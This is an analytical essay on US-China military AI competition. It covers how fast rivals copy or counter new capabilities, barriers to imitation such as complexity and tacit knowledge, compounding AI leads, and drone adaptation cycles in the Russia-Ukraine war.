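# Arms-Race Dynamics in Military AI: Fast Imitation, Short-Lived Advantage and the Race to Scale

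## The claim that advantages in military AI do not last

Military AI means the machine-learning and autonomous systems that armed forces use, from software that sorts intelligence to drones that steer themselves to a target. The United States and China are both building such systems while watching each other's progress, and much of the debate about their rivalry is about how long a technical lead can last.

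Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) suggest in *China's AI Arsenal* that an advantage in military AI may not last long. The three are researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and their essay, published in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, draws on thousands of procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Many of the Chinese projects look like American ones. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative set out to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones, and the PLA is also seeking large numbers of small, cheap drones. Other PLA requests closely resemble Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon programme that uses AI and computer networks to connect command centres, troops and weapons across the services.

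Bresnick and colleagues infer from such parallels, especially matching experiments with targeting algorithms and cyber-operations, that Washington and Beijing may lock themselves into a rapid cycle of technical change. Because many defence technologies evolve quickly, an advantage may be "hard won but ultimately short-lived", and the winner will be whichever force develops and scales up new capabilities faster.

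This argument contains three propositions, and its bearing on war and peace adds a fourth. Any of them could be true while the next is false:

1. Rivals copy or counter a new capability quickly.
2. Their copying and countering wears away the first side's lead.
3. Once leads are brief, fielding at scale (putting a capability into the hands of enough trained units to affect a campaign) counts for more than inventing it.
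4. Competition of this sort affects the stability of relations between the two countries.

Similarity between two programmes is weak evidence of copying, because two militaries that draw on the same commercial drones and open research could arrive at similar requests independently. The time between the first use of a capability and a rival's first effective copy or response would be more informative. This interval can be called the adaptation cycle.

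A lead can also survive quick copying, because a military that copies a drone may still lack the skill to use it well. Bresnick and colleagues themselves point out that in Ukraine the ability to train drone operators, plan attacks and avoid destroying friendly drones has mattered as much as the drones. They add that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data needed to train military AI, such as classified images of equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars.

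Short-lived advantages favor scale only if factories and training units can work faster than weapons become obsolete. Suppose a new drone works for six months before the enemy learns to jam it. A force that fields 10,000 of them in the first month gets most of the benefit, but one that takes two years to accumulate 10,000 ends up with drones that no longer work. Bresnick and colleagues ask Washington for more urgent prototyping as well as scale, though they call scale "perhaps most important".

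On stability, they fear that the PLA, short of experienced officers, will rely too heavily on software that misreads a military or diplomatic signal, or that one side will feed false data to the other's systems and cause an escalation that neither wanted. These risks have little to do with how long a lead lasts, and the essay leaves open whether a short-lived advantage could be dangerous for other reasons or even reassuring.

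### What military AI includes

AI is a general-purpose technology, not itself a weapon. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have uses across whole industries. Armed forces use it to support decisions, help find targets and let machines operate with less human control.

A decision-support system gathers and analyses data and suggests actions to a commander. Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is meant to do this for planning joint operations. The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System for targeting and to give commanders a picture of the battlefield. As an example of autonomy, the PLA is working on swarms of aerial drones that are meant to identify and track an adversary and coordinate their attacks on it.

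There is no reason to expect advantages in different kinds of military AI to last equally long. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy can recover and study it. Command software, such as a planning tool, may never leave the server it runs on, so a rival sees only what the forces using it do. Evidence about drones is the easiest to find, but applying it to command software requires further argument.

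### Imitation and countermeasures

A rival can respond to a new capability through imitation, by copying, reverse engineering or buying it. It can also develop a countermeasure, a device or tactic that makes the capability less useful. Imitation gives both sides the weapon, while a good countermeasure may leave neither with much use for it. Either response shrinks the inventor's advantage, and sometimes everyone ends up worse off. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French research spurred German interest in chemical weapons, which led to more suffering on both sides without a significant military advantage for either.

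In *Deterring or Spiralling*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) consider countermeasures nearly as certain as Newton's third law. Hardened bunkers led to bunker-busting bombs, and better radar led to stealth aircraft. Their main example is the American F-117 Nighthawk. Soviet-made surface-to-air missiles had brought down American bombers over Vietnam and inflicted heavy losses on the Israeli air force in 1973. In 1974, a Pentagon advisory board judged that Soviet air defences would probably keep NATO aircraft from many targets in Eastern Europe. American engineers responded by designing the Nighthawk with flat surfaces that reflected less radar energy back to its source, and the United States used it heavily in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, anti-aircraft fire hit two Nighthawks and brought one down. That loss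 and the arrival of the newer F-22 led to the end of the programme.

The example supports the idea that countermeasures eventually appear, but it is little evidence that they appear quickly. Eight years passed between the Gulf War and the shoot-down, and the loss of one aircraft does not show that stealth had stopped working. The F-117 became obsolete partly because the United States built a newer aircraft. If military AI moves in cycles of months, it must differ from stealth in some way.

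Dependence on data may be one weakness of military AI. Some of the decision tools that the PLA has requested draw on open sources, and Bresnick and colleagues describe how an adversary might degrade them by flooding social media with false signals or disrupting commercial satellite imagery. An adversary could use either tactic without understanding the software or building its own.

### Intelligentization

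Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization supplied ships, tanks and aircraft that the PLA once lacked. Informatization connects those platforms and their sensors through data links and networks. Intelligentization uses AI to automate operations and support decisions. Bresnick and colleagues find significant progress on the first two stages and an urgent push on the third.

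China's push for military AI rests on a theory of war. Chinese strategists expect future wars to be confrontations between "systems of systems", in which each side tries to paralyse the command centres, logistics hubs and strike forces on which the other depends. AI would help operators find the weak points and speed up decisions. According to the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the PLA measures its concepts and capabilities against the United States, which it regards as the "strong enemy". By 2027 the PLA is supposed to be able to win a decisive victory over Taiwan and to counterbalance the United States in the nuclear and other strategic domains. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) gives later target dates of 2035 for "basically achieving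 full modernization" and 2049 for a world-class military.

According to Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, the five-year plan outline that Beijing released in March 2026 is the first under Xi Jinping to refer to unmanned and intelligent warfare and to an intelligentized military system. It also promises "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the armed forces more quickly. Tang is cautious about what this proves. Many of the plan's other goals have appeared before, which he takes as a sign that earlier reforms fell short. As early as 2019, the PLA's newspaper warned that the entry of civilian firms into military work had slowed or stalled in some regions. China clearly wants to match American capabilities, but it is much less clear how fast its institutions can absorb them.

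### The security dilemma and strategic stability

Two countries may compete in this way even if neither wants a fight. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size also threatened other countries' coasts and trade, whatever Britain intended.

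The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. An invented example illustrates Jervis's reasoning about the second factor. Suppose a state can offset a rival's extra dollar of arms by spending 50 cents on defence. The rival responds with 25 cents, the state with 12.5, and so on. Their combined extra spending approaches two dollars, and the build-up levels off. If each response had to cost more than the spending that provoked it, the total would grow without limit. Jervis separates this from the question of whether, with given forces, it is better to strike first, which determines how dangerous a crisis is.

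Defensive uses of military AI seem hard to tell from offensive ones. Software that tracks ships can serve a blockade or the defence against one, and an outside observer can learn little about its purpose from the hardware. Speed is another problem. Scharre argues that if one side automates to react faster, the other feels pressure to automate too, and both may end up with less control over their forces than before. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if a competitor's machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

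Another of Jervis's variables is how much a state risks by falling behind for a while. A country that no surprise attack can destroy has time to respond, so it need not match every new weapon at once. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued that the American margin of safety would hold even if the Soviet Union gained a lead. Supporters thought that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The danger of a six-month lead in AI likewise depends on what a country could do with it in that time.

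Such fears threaten strategic stability. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) notes that people use the term for anything from the absence of incentives to fire first to general harmony among nations. It is usually defined as a combination of crisis stability, which means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, which means that neither has an incentive to build up its nuclear force. Acton sees both as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces might launch them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or build more of them over years. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he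 had learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike.

These definitions concern nuclear weapons, which most military AI does not involve. But non-nuclear systems may threaten nuclear ones, so Acton includes conventional weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable, describes how plentiful sensors, AI that processes intelligence and precise conventional weapons might together expose mobile missiles and submarines that were once safe. It also says AI could help stability by sifting data well in a crisis and so reducing misperception. A state's belief that its arsenal is vulnerable may matter more than the actual vulnerability.

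Chinese writers have also doubted the concept of strategic stability. Acton reported in 2013 that much of their literature treats balance and symmetry as essential to it, and concludes that the classic theory does not apply directly to two countries so unequal in power. This objection weakens as China's arsenal grows.

### Arms races and the rival views

Competition in military AI is usually called an "arms race", but Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, defined the term more strictly than headlines do. He reserved it for simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by competition between them rather than by domestic politics. The rivals must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. According to Scharre, Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical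 norm, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25 percent.

Wallace multiplied the two sides' smoothed growth rates to capture whether both were building up at the same time. Two countries growing at 12 percent each score 144, while a pair growing at 20 and 4 percent scores only 80, though both pairs of rates add up to 24. Uneven growth can still score as high as even growth, since rates of 36 and 4 percent also give 144. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, records substantial criticism of the index.

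China's overall budget has grown quickly but has not reached this threshold. The Department of War reports that the announced budget has nearly doubled since 2013, Xi's first full year as party leader, which is growth of roughly 6 percent a year. However, total spending is a crude measure of investment in AI, because a military can shift money from tanks to software without changing the total, and the software may cost little compared with the ships and aircraft it guides.

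Analysts who agree that the two countries are competing disagree about how the competition will develop. Bresnick and colleagues argue that leads fade quickly. Others expect leads to compound, because AI raises productivity and each gain enlarges the economy that pays for the next. A third group argues that advanced weapons are hard to copy, even for a determined rival. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, cites Chinese defence experts who describe serious obstacles on China's side. Scharre applies Wallace's test to AI spending, concludes that there is no arms race, and prefers the term "security dilemma".

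## Why a military lead may fade quickly or endure

How long a military lead lasts depends on what a rival must acquire to match it. This can range from commercial parts and software that anyone can download to decades of engineering experience that nobody has written down. Scholars of military innovation disagree about which end of this range AI is closer to. Some writers think it fits neither, because AI can speed up its own development.

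### Commercial technology and adoption capacity

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, observes that technologies with commercial uses generally spread faster than purely military ones, because companies have their own reasons to sell or copy them. Railways let nineteenth-century armies mass troops faster, but commercial demand for fast shipping led to dense rail networks around the world, which made it difficult for any army to keep an advantage from rail.

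AI could follow the same course. Software that tags holiday photographs does much the same job as the software in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video. Google opened its machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow to the public in 2015. Training a complex model takes a lot of computing hardware, but running it takes much less, and once trained, it can spread like other software.

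Horowitz expects that if leads are hard to keep, the main powers will end up with systems of similar quality and seek an advantage in numbers. Eight years later, Bresnick and colleagues also argued that short-lived leads would push rivals to compete on scale. Horowitz also expects more competitors than the comparison with the space race suggests. Two governments raced to the moon, whereas companies and states in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States competed in steel, chemicals and electricity around 1900.

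Horowitz takes equally seriously the possibility that a military lead will last. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart. Even image recognition needs protection against hacking and deception in military use that it doesn't need on a shopping site, and some military components depend on classified knowledge. Rivals that couldn't adapt civilian technology would have to steal the military version or work backwards from what they could observe, so early adopters would keep their lead for longer. Horowitz gives no probabilities, and in 2018 he judged that no use of AI yet amounted to a military innovation. His article is therefore better evidence about what makes AI spread than about how fast it will spread.

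Access to a technology also does not ensure that a military can use it well. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe could get railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, yet the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz proposed a theory to explain such differences based on adoption capacity, the money and organisational ability that a military needs to put an innovation to use. The financial requirement depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial. The organisational requirement grows when an innovation disrupts what a military sees as its central task, or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

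The aircraft carrier made heavy demands of both kinds. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but, as the world's best battleship navy, at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot for its guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned carriers into mobile airfields. Other countries saw that this worked but could not copy it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

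A leader can thus keep its advantage after the rival has the hardware. It can also lose to a rival that has the same hardware and fewer habits to give up. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but only Germany had worked out blitzkrieg. Horowitz saw signs of such habits in the US Navy. After testing the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, the Navy passed over an armed successor and bought the MQ-25 drone, which refuels crewed aircraft. Software like Maven's meets less resistance, because sorting video does not threaten the people who run an air force.

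This theory is easier to apply after the fact than in advance. Horowitz concedes that arguments from a military's culture risk being circular, since it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. Scholars also disagree about what would count as a test of the theory. Horowitz had applied it to suicide bombing, among other innovations, and in an exchange on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF he and two critics, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argued over whether an organisation's size should predict its adoption of the tactic.

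### Complexity as a barrier to imitation

The same two critics, Gilli and Gilli (2019), make the main case for long-lasting leads. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* argues that copying the most advanced weapons has become harder over the past 150 years, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. Copying is cheaper and faster than inventing only if the copier has laboratories, factories and skilled people good enough to use a foreign design, and the inventor's know-how reaches the copier.

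Complexity has undermined both. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows much faster than the number of parts. As a rough illustration, 300 parts form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 form about 45 billion. Software has grown even faster. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

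Much of the knowledge needed to build such a machine is tacit, meaning that engineers gain it from experience and cannot fully write it down, so a thief with the blueprints still lacks it. The Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. Even the inventor of a technology can lose the knowledge needed to make it. When the US Navy needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, which dated from the 1980s, few records remained and nearly all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

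To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship whose big guns gave it the firepower of two or three older ships. It made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany was poorly placed to respond. It had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed German research on turbines. German yards had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but continued with obsolete designs until late 1905.

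Germany nonetheless copied the new battleship within three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners, and Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as effective as 8-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit their target.

China had far more help when it set out to match the F-22, the stealth fighter that the United States commissioned in 2005. Its economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 percent between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including stealth fighter designs. China also obtained the F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, built Russian fighters under licence, and spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015.

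Copying the F-22 saved China almost no time and not much money on its J-20 fighter. Work on the J-20 began in the late 1990s and it entered service in 2017, while the F-22 had taken about twenty years. The J-20 entered service with older and weaker engines than its designers had intended, and with small forward wings that make it easier for radar to detect. Gilli and Gilli put the saving per aircraft at 14 to 20 percent, although the prices they cite ($100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) work out at 16 to 30 percent.

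Two cases cannot isolate the effect of complexity, because a battleship and a fighter differ in many other ways. Robert Farley, an academic who writes on military technology, objected that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth needed new research. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its time and depended on very recent inventions, such as long-range fire control. The F-22, meanwhile, refined the stealth of the F-117. On radar, the F-117 looked about as big as a golf ball and the F-22 about as big as a marble.

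This weakens Farley's objection but does not refute it, because a refinement of stealth may still be unusually hard to copy. Horowitz calls stealth an outlier, uniquely difficult to imitate among the military technologies of the past few hundred years. If he is right, the J-20 is a poor guide to how long an ordinary lead lasts.

Whether a lead has faded also depends on what counts as catching up. Gilli and Gilli found that China's J-20 was not as good as the F-22. An undated commentary on the defence website 19FortyFive reports that a second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35A, is in low-rate production, and that China could eventually deliver more stealth aircraft a year than the United States. Another commentary on the same site expresses doubt that China can match much more than the stealthy shape of American aircraft. Both commentaries may be correct. The United States stopped making the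 F-22 in 2011, after building fewer than 200, and a large enough force of somewhat worse fighters could offset its quality.

A country can also lose its lead to countermeasures, which could make a weapon ineffective long before rivals are able to copy it. Gilli and Gilli accept that countermeasures can be very effective but set them aside, because being able to sink aircraft carriers does not enable a country to send its own air power across an ocean. That distinction matters more for who becomes a great power than for how long an advantage lasts. They also note, in the War on the Rocks article *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, that better radar and signal processing have eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft.

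### Cheap drones and software

The argument that complexity slows imitation largely doesn't apply to small attack drones. A workshop can assemble one from commercial parts, so the difficulty is making enough of them. Gilli and Gilli describe the arms industry before the First World War similarly, saying that an industrial country needed capital and large production runs but little accumulated expertise. If cheap drones bring those conditions back, the country with the most factories has the advantage.

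Gilli and Gilli expected advanced autonomous aircraft to become about as complex and expensive as crewed ones. An uncrewed fighter that has to evade modern radar needs the same precise manufacturing and years of testing as the F-22.

It is harder to say whether a lead in software will last. A thief who steals a fighter's blueprints still has to build the aircraft, but one who steals a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the whole capability at once, given enough computers to run it. This would apply to a planning tool that works on ordinary servers. It applies much less to the software inside a weapon, which works only if it fits the hardware around it. A program that recognises ships from the signals of one country's radar may be of little use with another country's radar, and taking the weapon apart does not reveal the reasoning behind the code.

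AI may also lower the barrier to imitation. Gilli and Gilli attribute most delays in advanced weapons to software engineering. In 2019 they judged that machine learning could complement an engineer's intuition but not replace it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), AI coding agents have since taken on a crucial role in building new AI systems. If such agents also speed up the writing and testing of weapons software, they will help both the lagging country and the leader. But they will not supply the lagging country with wind tunnels, precise machine tools or test pilots.

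### Leads that compound

The use of AI to build AI is also the strongest reason to think a small lead could grow. A company whose models do much of its research would get better models sooner, and those models would then do even more of the research. The loop might extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely unless the world agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

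An invented example shows what this could do to a lead. Suppose AI systems double in capability every year and one country is six months ahead, so its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. Now suppose the leader's models take over its research, and its systems start to double in capability every month. Six months later, the rival reaches the level the leader had when its models took over. The rival is still six months behind, but the leader's systems have doubled six times and are now 64 times as capable as the rival's.

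The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States should seek a "decisive economic and military advantage" through advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, in which one side is superior enough to dominate the world. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its hidden missiles or designing an impenetrable missile defence.

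Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that leads in AI do not last. Abiri, a law professor in China, argues mainly against the belief that countries should give up safety rules to stay ahead. Giving them up makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead. Those who think it does cite the cost of data centres, American export controls on advanced chips, and how hard it is for customers to switch from one company's AI to another's.

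Abiri, however, points to 2024 as evidence that a lead can fade quickly. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in AI, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Yet on one public ranking of chatbots, the American lead shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in thirteen months. Abiri gives several reasons. The cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, so followers could repeat the leader's work much more cheaply. Developers released about two thirds of the foundation models of 2023 openly. Researchers also change jobs often and take their methods with them, and 47 percent of the top AI researchers in 2022 had done their first degree in China.

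Abiri and the Gillis both discuss tacit knowledge and reach opposite conclusions, but both could be right. The number of people who hold the knowledge between them probably matters more than whether anyone has written it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, and one who defected could pass on only a fraction of what they knew together. If a few dozen people understand how to train a leading AI model, hiring some of them could be enough to copy it.

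Abiri's evidence has a serious gap as an answer to the compounding argument. It comes from years when people did most of the research, so it shows that followers could keep up with leaders who depended on human effort, but not that they would keep up with a leader whose AI did the work. When Abiri discusses self-improving AI directly, he relies mainly on regulatory precedents such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he credits with channelling research into defence while stigmatising offensive programmes. These precedents are relevant to whether rules put a country at a disadvantage, but they do not settle whether imitators would keep up with a leader whose AI improves itself.

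Theft is a better objection, because a rival that stole the leader's weights at the end of the six months in the example above would wipe out a 64-fold disadvantage in one step. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But the leader would guard such a model closely, and a thief with fewer chips could run fewer copies of it.

A research lead also has to become a military one. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks a state could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a much more powerful state cannot always impose its will on an opponent. The United States was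 far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three, and China is a much stronger opponent than any of them.

A lead could still compound, because AI already contributes to AI research and nobody knows how far that feedback loop can go. But for the lead to decide a war, the leader must turn new designs into weapons and train units to use them before its rival copies, steals or counters the designs, or attacks because it fears the new weapons.

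### Fielding time and the useful window

The race between fielding and adaptation comes down to a subtraction. Suppose that the first use of a system reveals it, and that a military sends each unit into action as soon as it arrives. The period in which the whole force is both in service and still effective is then:

useful window = rival's adaptation cycle − time needed to field at scale

If the result is negative, there is no window. The rival has its answer before the force is complete.

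In a hypothetical case, two militaries each want a force of 10,000 drones, and the rival needs three months to find an effective countermeasure. One military can field the full force in two months and the other in twelve, each at a steady rate. For simplicity, no drones are lost, and all of them become useless the day the countermeasure appears. A drone-month is one working drone in service for one month.

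| | Fielding takes 2 months | Fielding takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Useful window at full strength | 1 month | None (the countermeasure comes 9 months early) |
| Drones in service when the countermeasure appears | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Effective use if each drone goes into action on arrival | 20,000 drone-months | 3,750 drone-months |
| Effective use if the military waits until it has all 10,000 | 30,000 drone-months | 30,000 drone-months |

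The faster military gets more than five times as much use out of the same invention, and would even if the slower one had thought of the drone first. This is the main argument for scale. But the result depends on the rival responding quickly. If the rival needed twenty years, as China did to produce its answer to the F-22, the windows would be 238 and 228 months, and a ten-month difference in fielding would hardly matter.

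The last row of the table shows why a military might hide a new system until it has many units. Hiding raises the faster military's total by half and multiplies the slower one's by eight. But the slower one has to keep its secret for a year. With a 10 percent risk of exposure each month, it has a 28 percent chance of doing so, compared with 81 percent for the faster one, which needs only two months. Even if exposure made every drone worthless, hiding would still give both militaries a higher average total on these figures, with about 24,300 drone-months for the faster and 8,500 for the slower.

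These calculations leave out most of the disadvantages of secrecy. A military at war may be unable to wait a year for weapons it could use now. Units cannot practise openly with a hidden system, and adoption capacity depends on practice. Nobody learns how the system performs against a real enemy, so all 10,000 drones may share a flaw that using the first ten in combat would have revealed. A weapon also cannot deter an adversary that does not know it exists.

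The subtraction also understates the window, because the rival has to field its countermeasure at scale too. If it needs four months after the first success to equip its units with jammers, the drones remain useful in many places for up to seven months. The faster military then has a window of five months, while the slower one still has none. An inventor that can change its drones' software within weeks may extend the window by making the new jammers obsolete. The contest then depends on how quickly each side can spread a change through forces already in the field.

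Secrecy also harms both countries. Horowitz points out that progress in military AI is inherently hard to measure, unlike the construction of an aircraft carrier, so countries will tend to assume the worst about their rivals. If each knows that the other has good reason to hide new weapons until it has thousands of them, the absence of visible weapons no longer reassures either country.

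## Copying and countering in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

The Russian and Ukrainian armies have copied and countered each other's drones almost continuously since February 2022, and their war is the best record of how long an adaptation cycle lasts. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), covers eight groups of technologies from 2022 to 2025. It draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, manufacturers, officials and volunteers, and on open sources ranging from military bloggers to specialist journals. Some companies refused to take part or to share technical data, and the researchers warn that tactical lessons can go out of date within weeks. Because most of the interviews were with Ukrainians, the study is stronger on what Ukrainian units faced than on how Russian units learned.

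### From camera drones to machine vision

In spring 2022, Ukrainian troops used the Mavic, a small camera drone that the Chinese company DJI sells to the public, to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away, beyond the horizon. Russian armour could no longer approach unseen. Russia responded with large truck-mounted jammers, which drowned out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. By autumn, Ukrainian crews had added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, and their drones reached 10.5 kilometres.

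First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset and flies into the target, appeared early in 2023. An FPV drone could both find and destroy a vehicle, whereas scout drones had mostly found targets for other weapons. During that year, jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier or vehicle could carry. Signals specialists worked out which frequencies the enemy's drones were using so that the small jammers could concentrate on those.

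Fibre-optic control, which spread in 2024, replaced the radio link with a cable, so jammers did not work against drones that had it. Machine vision followed in 2025. A small computer with its own camera takes over from the pilot for the last few hundred metres of an attack, where jamming or terrain often breaks the radio link. The simplest versions follow a patch of contrast in the image, while more advanced ones recognise types of object and can keep tracking a target against a cluttered background.

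| Step | Began | What it defeated | What answered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drones | Spring 2022 | Surprise by armoured columns | Truck-mounted jammers, within about six months |
| Truck-mounted jammers | 2022 | Radio links of unmodified drones | Amplifiers and remote antennas, by autumn 2022 |
| FPV strike drones | Early 2023 | Vehicles and troops near the front | Portable jammers, during 2023 |
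| Portable jammers | 2023 | Radio links of FPV drones | Fibre-optic control, from 2024 |
| Fibre-optic control | 2024 | Jammers and radio detectors | Guns, nets and wire, with partial success |
| Machine-vision guidance | 2025 | Jamming in the final approach | Physical interception, with partial success |

Kostiuk and colleagues give a start date for each step but no end date, so the durations are inferences. Judging by these dates, the other side took between a few months and about a year to find a serious counter to a new type of drone or jammer.

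None of these countermeasures drove drones from the battlefield. Drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and over 70 percent in 2025, while the two sides' combined drone output rose from thousands to millions a year. The Ifri team's source for these figures is an interview with the commander of a Ukrainian drone platoon, but other estimates are close. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, a 2026 analysis by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts the share in the front-line zone at 75 to 85 percent, and The Kyiv Independent puts it at around 80. Part of the rise may reflect Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells, a gap that cheap FPV drones partly filled, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*.

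Individual drone models went out of date quickly, and neither side kept its lead over the other for long. But small drones as a class became deadlier every year for both armies.

Jamming did more lasting harm to Excalibur, a much more expensive American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Specialists at Dignitas, a Ukrainian foundation, told the Ifri team that Russian jamming cut the shell's accuracy from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Ukrainian crews could not refit the sealed shell in a workshop as they could a drone.

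### How fast the cycle turns

The best-known estimate of the cycle is shorter than the Ifri dates suggest. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at a research organisation in Virginia, surveyed the war in summer 2025 and concluded that the two sides were developing new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thinks the cycle usually takes a few months and occasionally a few weeks, for instance when Russian units change frequencies to evade jamming. Both estimates appear in an article by the journalist David Axe for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

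These estimates probably measure revisions to existing drones, while the Ifri sequence tracks shifts from one type of drone to the next. A crew with a laptop and a soldering iron may be able to change a drone's frequency, but fibre-optic control required new reels, different airframes and retrained pilots. Many quick revisions took place during the shift from one type to the next.

The difference matters because a fast producer can field a weapon in quantity within a year but not within two weeks. Axe does not say how many cases Bendett's range is based on, so it is safer to treat the range as an informed judgement than as a measurement.

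### Fog and thermal cameras

Axe illustrates the fast cycle with an episode from late 2025. Russian commanders had largely parked their armoured vehicles because drones destroyed any that moved. In autumn they began to wait for thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras that most Ukrainian drones carried. In early November, Russian vehicles drove through the fog and broke into Ukrainian lines around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat through fog. Axe reports that Russian gains peaked at around 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to four a day by the end of the year.

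The unit in those figures is almost certainly wrong. At 27 square miles a day, Russia would have taken 189 square miles in a week, but Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Dec. 23, 2025* (2025) gives a total of 138 for the four weeks from 25 November. Axe took his numbers from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another Washington think tank. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025) gives the average Russian advance as 8.8 square kilometres a day in October, 21 in November and 15 in December. The daily advance therefore probably fell from a peak of 27 square kilometres, or about ten square miles, to a low of about one and a half square miles, which is still a fall of 85 percent.

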